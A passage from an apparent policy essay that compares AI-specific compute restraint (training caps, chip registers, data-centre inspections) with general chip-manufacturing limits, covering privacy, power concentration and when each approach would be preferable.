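This answer is convincing about factories and chip buyers, but it doesn't settle the complaint about AI users. Unlike a drug inspector counting pills, someone with access to an AI data centre might be able to read what millions of people ask. Replying to the critique, one of Plan A's authors said the plan would still work with a much larger share of private use. Allowing that would remove much of the access critics fear, so this concession matters more than the comparison with Xanax.

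Supporters of both plans also argue that doing nothing would concentrate power even more. Scher and colleagues expect that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. Plan A would make companies publish their research, and it predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. A commenter on the critique objected that any group of governments and companies able to carry out such a plan could also carry out a version without the protections, and would gain by doing so. The commenter concluded that only a complete halt avoids the problem.

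General restraint would concentrate power in a different way. If fabs stopped expanding, the companies that already own the most AI chips would keep their lead, because no newcomer could buy a comparable supply. A government that capped output might also have to decide which industries got chips first. This approach would not involve reading private conversations, but a few large companies would face less competition, and the public would know no more about what they were training.

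### When each would be the better choice

AI-specific restraint is the better choice if dangerous AI could arrive within about five years and needs a large data centre to train. A cap on training and a register of AI chips could take effect in time, without affecting phones and cars. Governments would need to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, or at least trust the devices that inspectors installed there.

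If governments refused inspections but could agree on what factories produce, a limit on high-bandwidth memory would be the best substitute. Although it would technically limit a general component, it would restrict AI within a year or two and have little effect on most other buyers. It would do little about chips that developers already own.

A node freeze makes sense as an addition to a strict agreement that has to last for decades. It would be worth considering if governments had already stopped most AI research and mainly worried that ordinary computers would slowly become powerful enough for people to get around the rules. They would not need to adopt it at the start. For the $1 billion training run, a freeze that began ten years into a complete research ban would still extend the agreement by 6 to 18 years.

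General restraint alone would be the better choice only if governments could control fabs but could not identify AI chips or monitor any data centres, and dangerous AI was at least ten years away. At present, AI chips are identifiable and the data centres are enormous. If better algorithms eventually let people train dangerous AI on computers they already own, neither kind of restraint would prevent it, because both mainly limit what people can buy.
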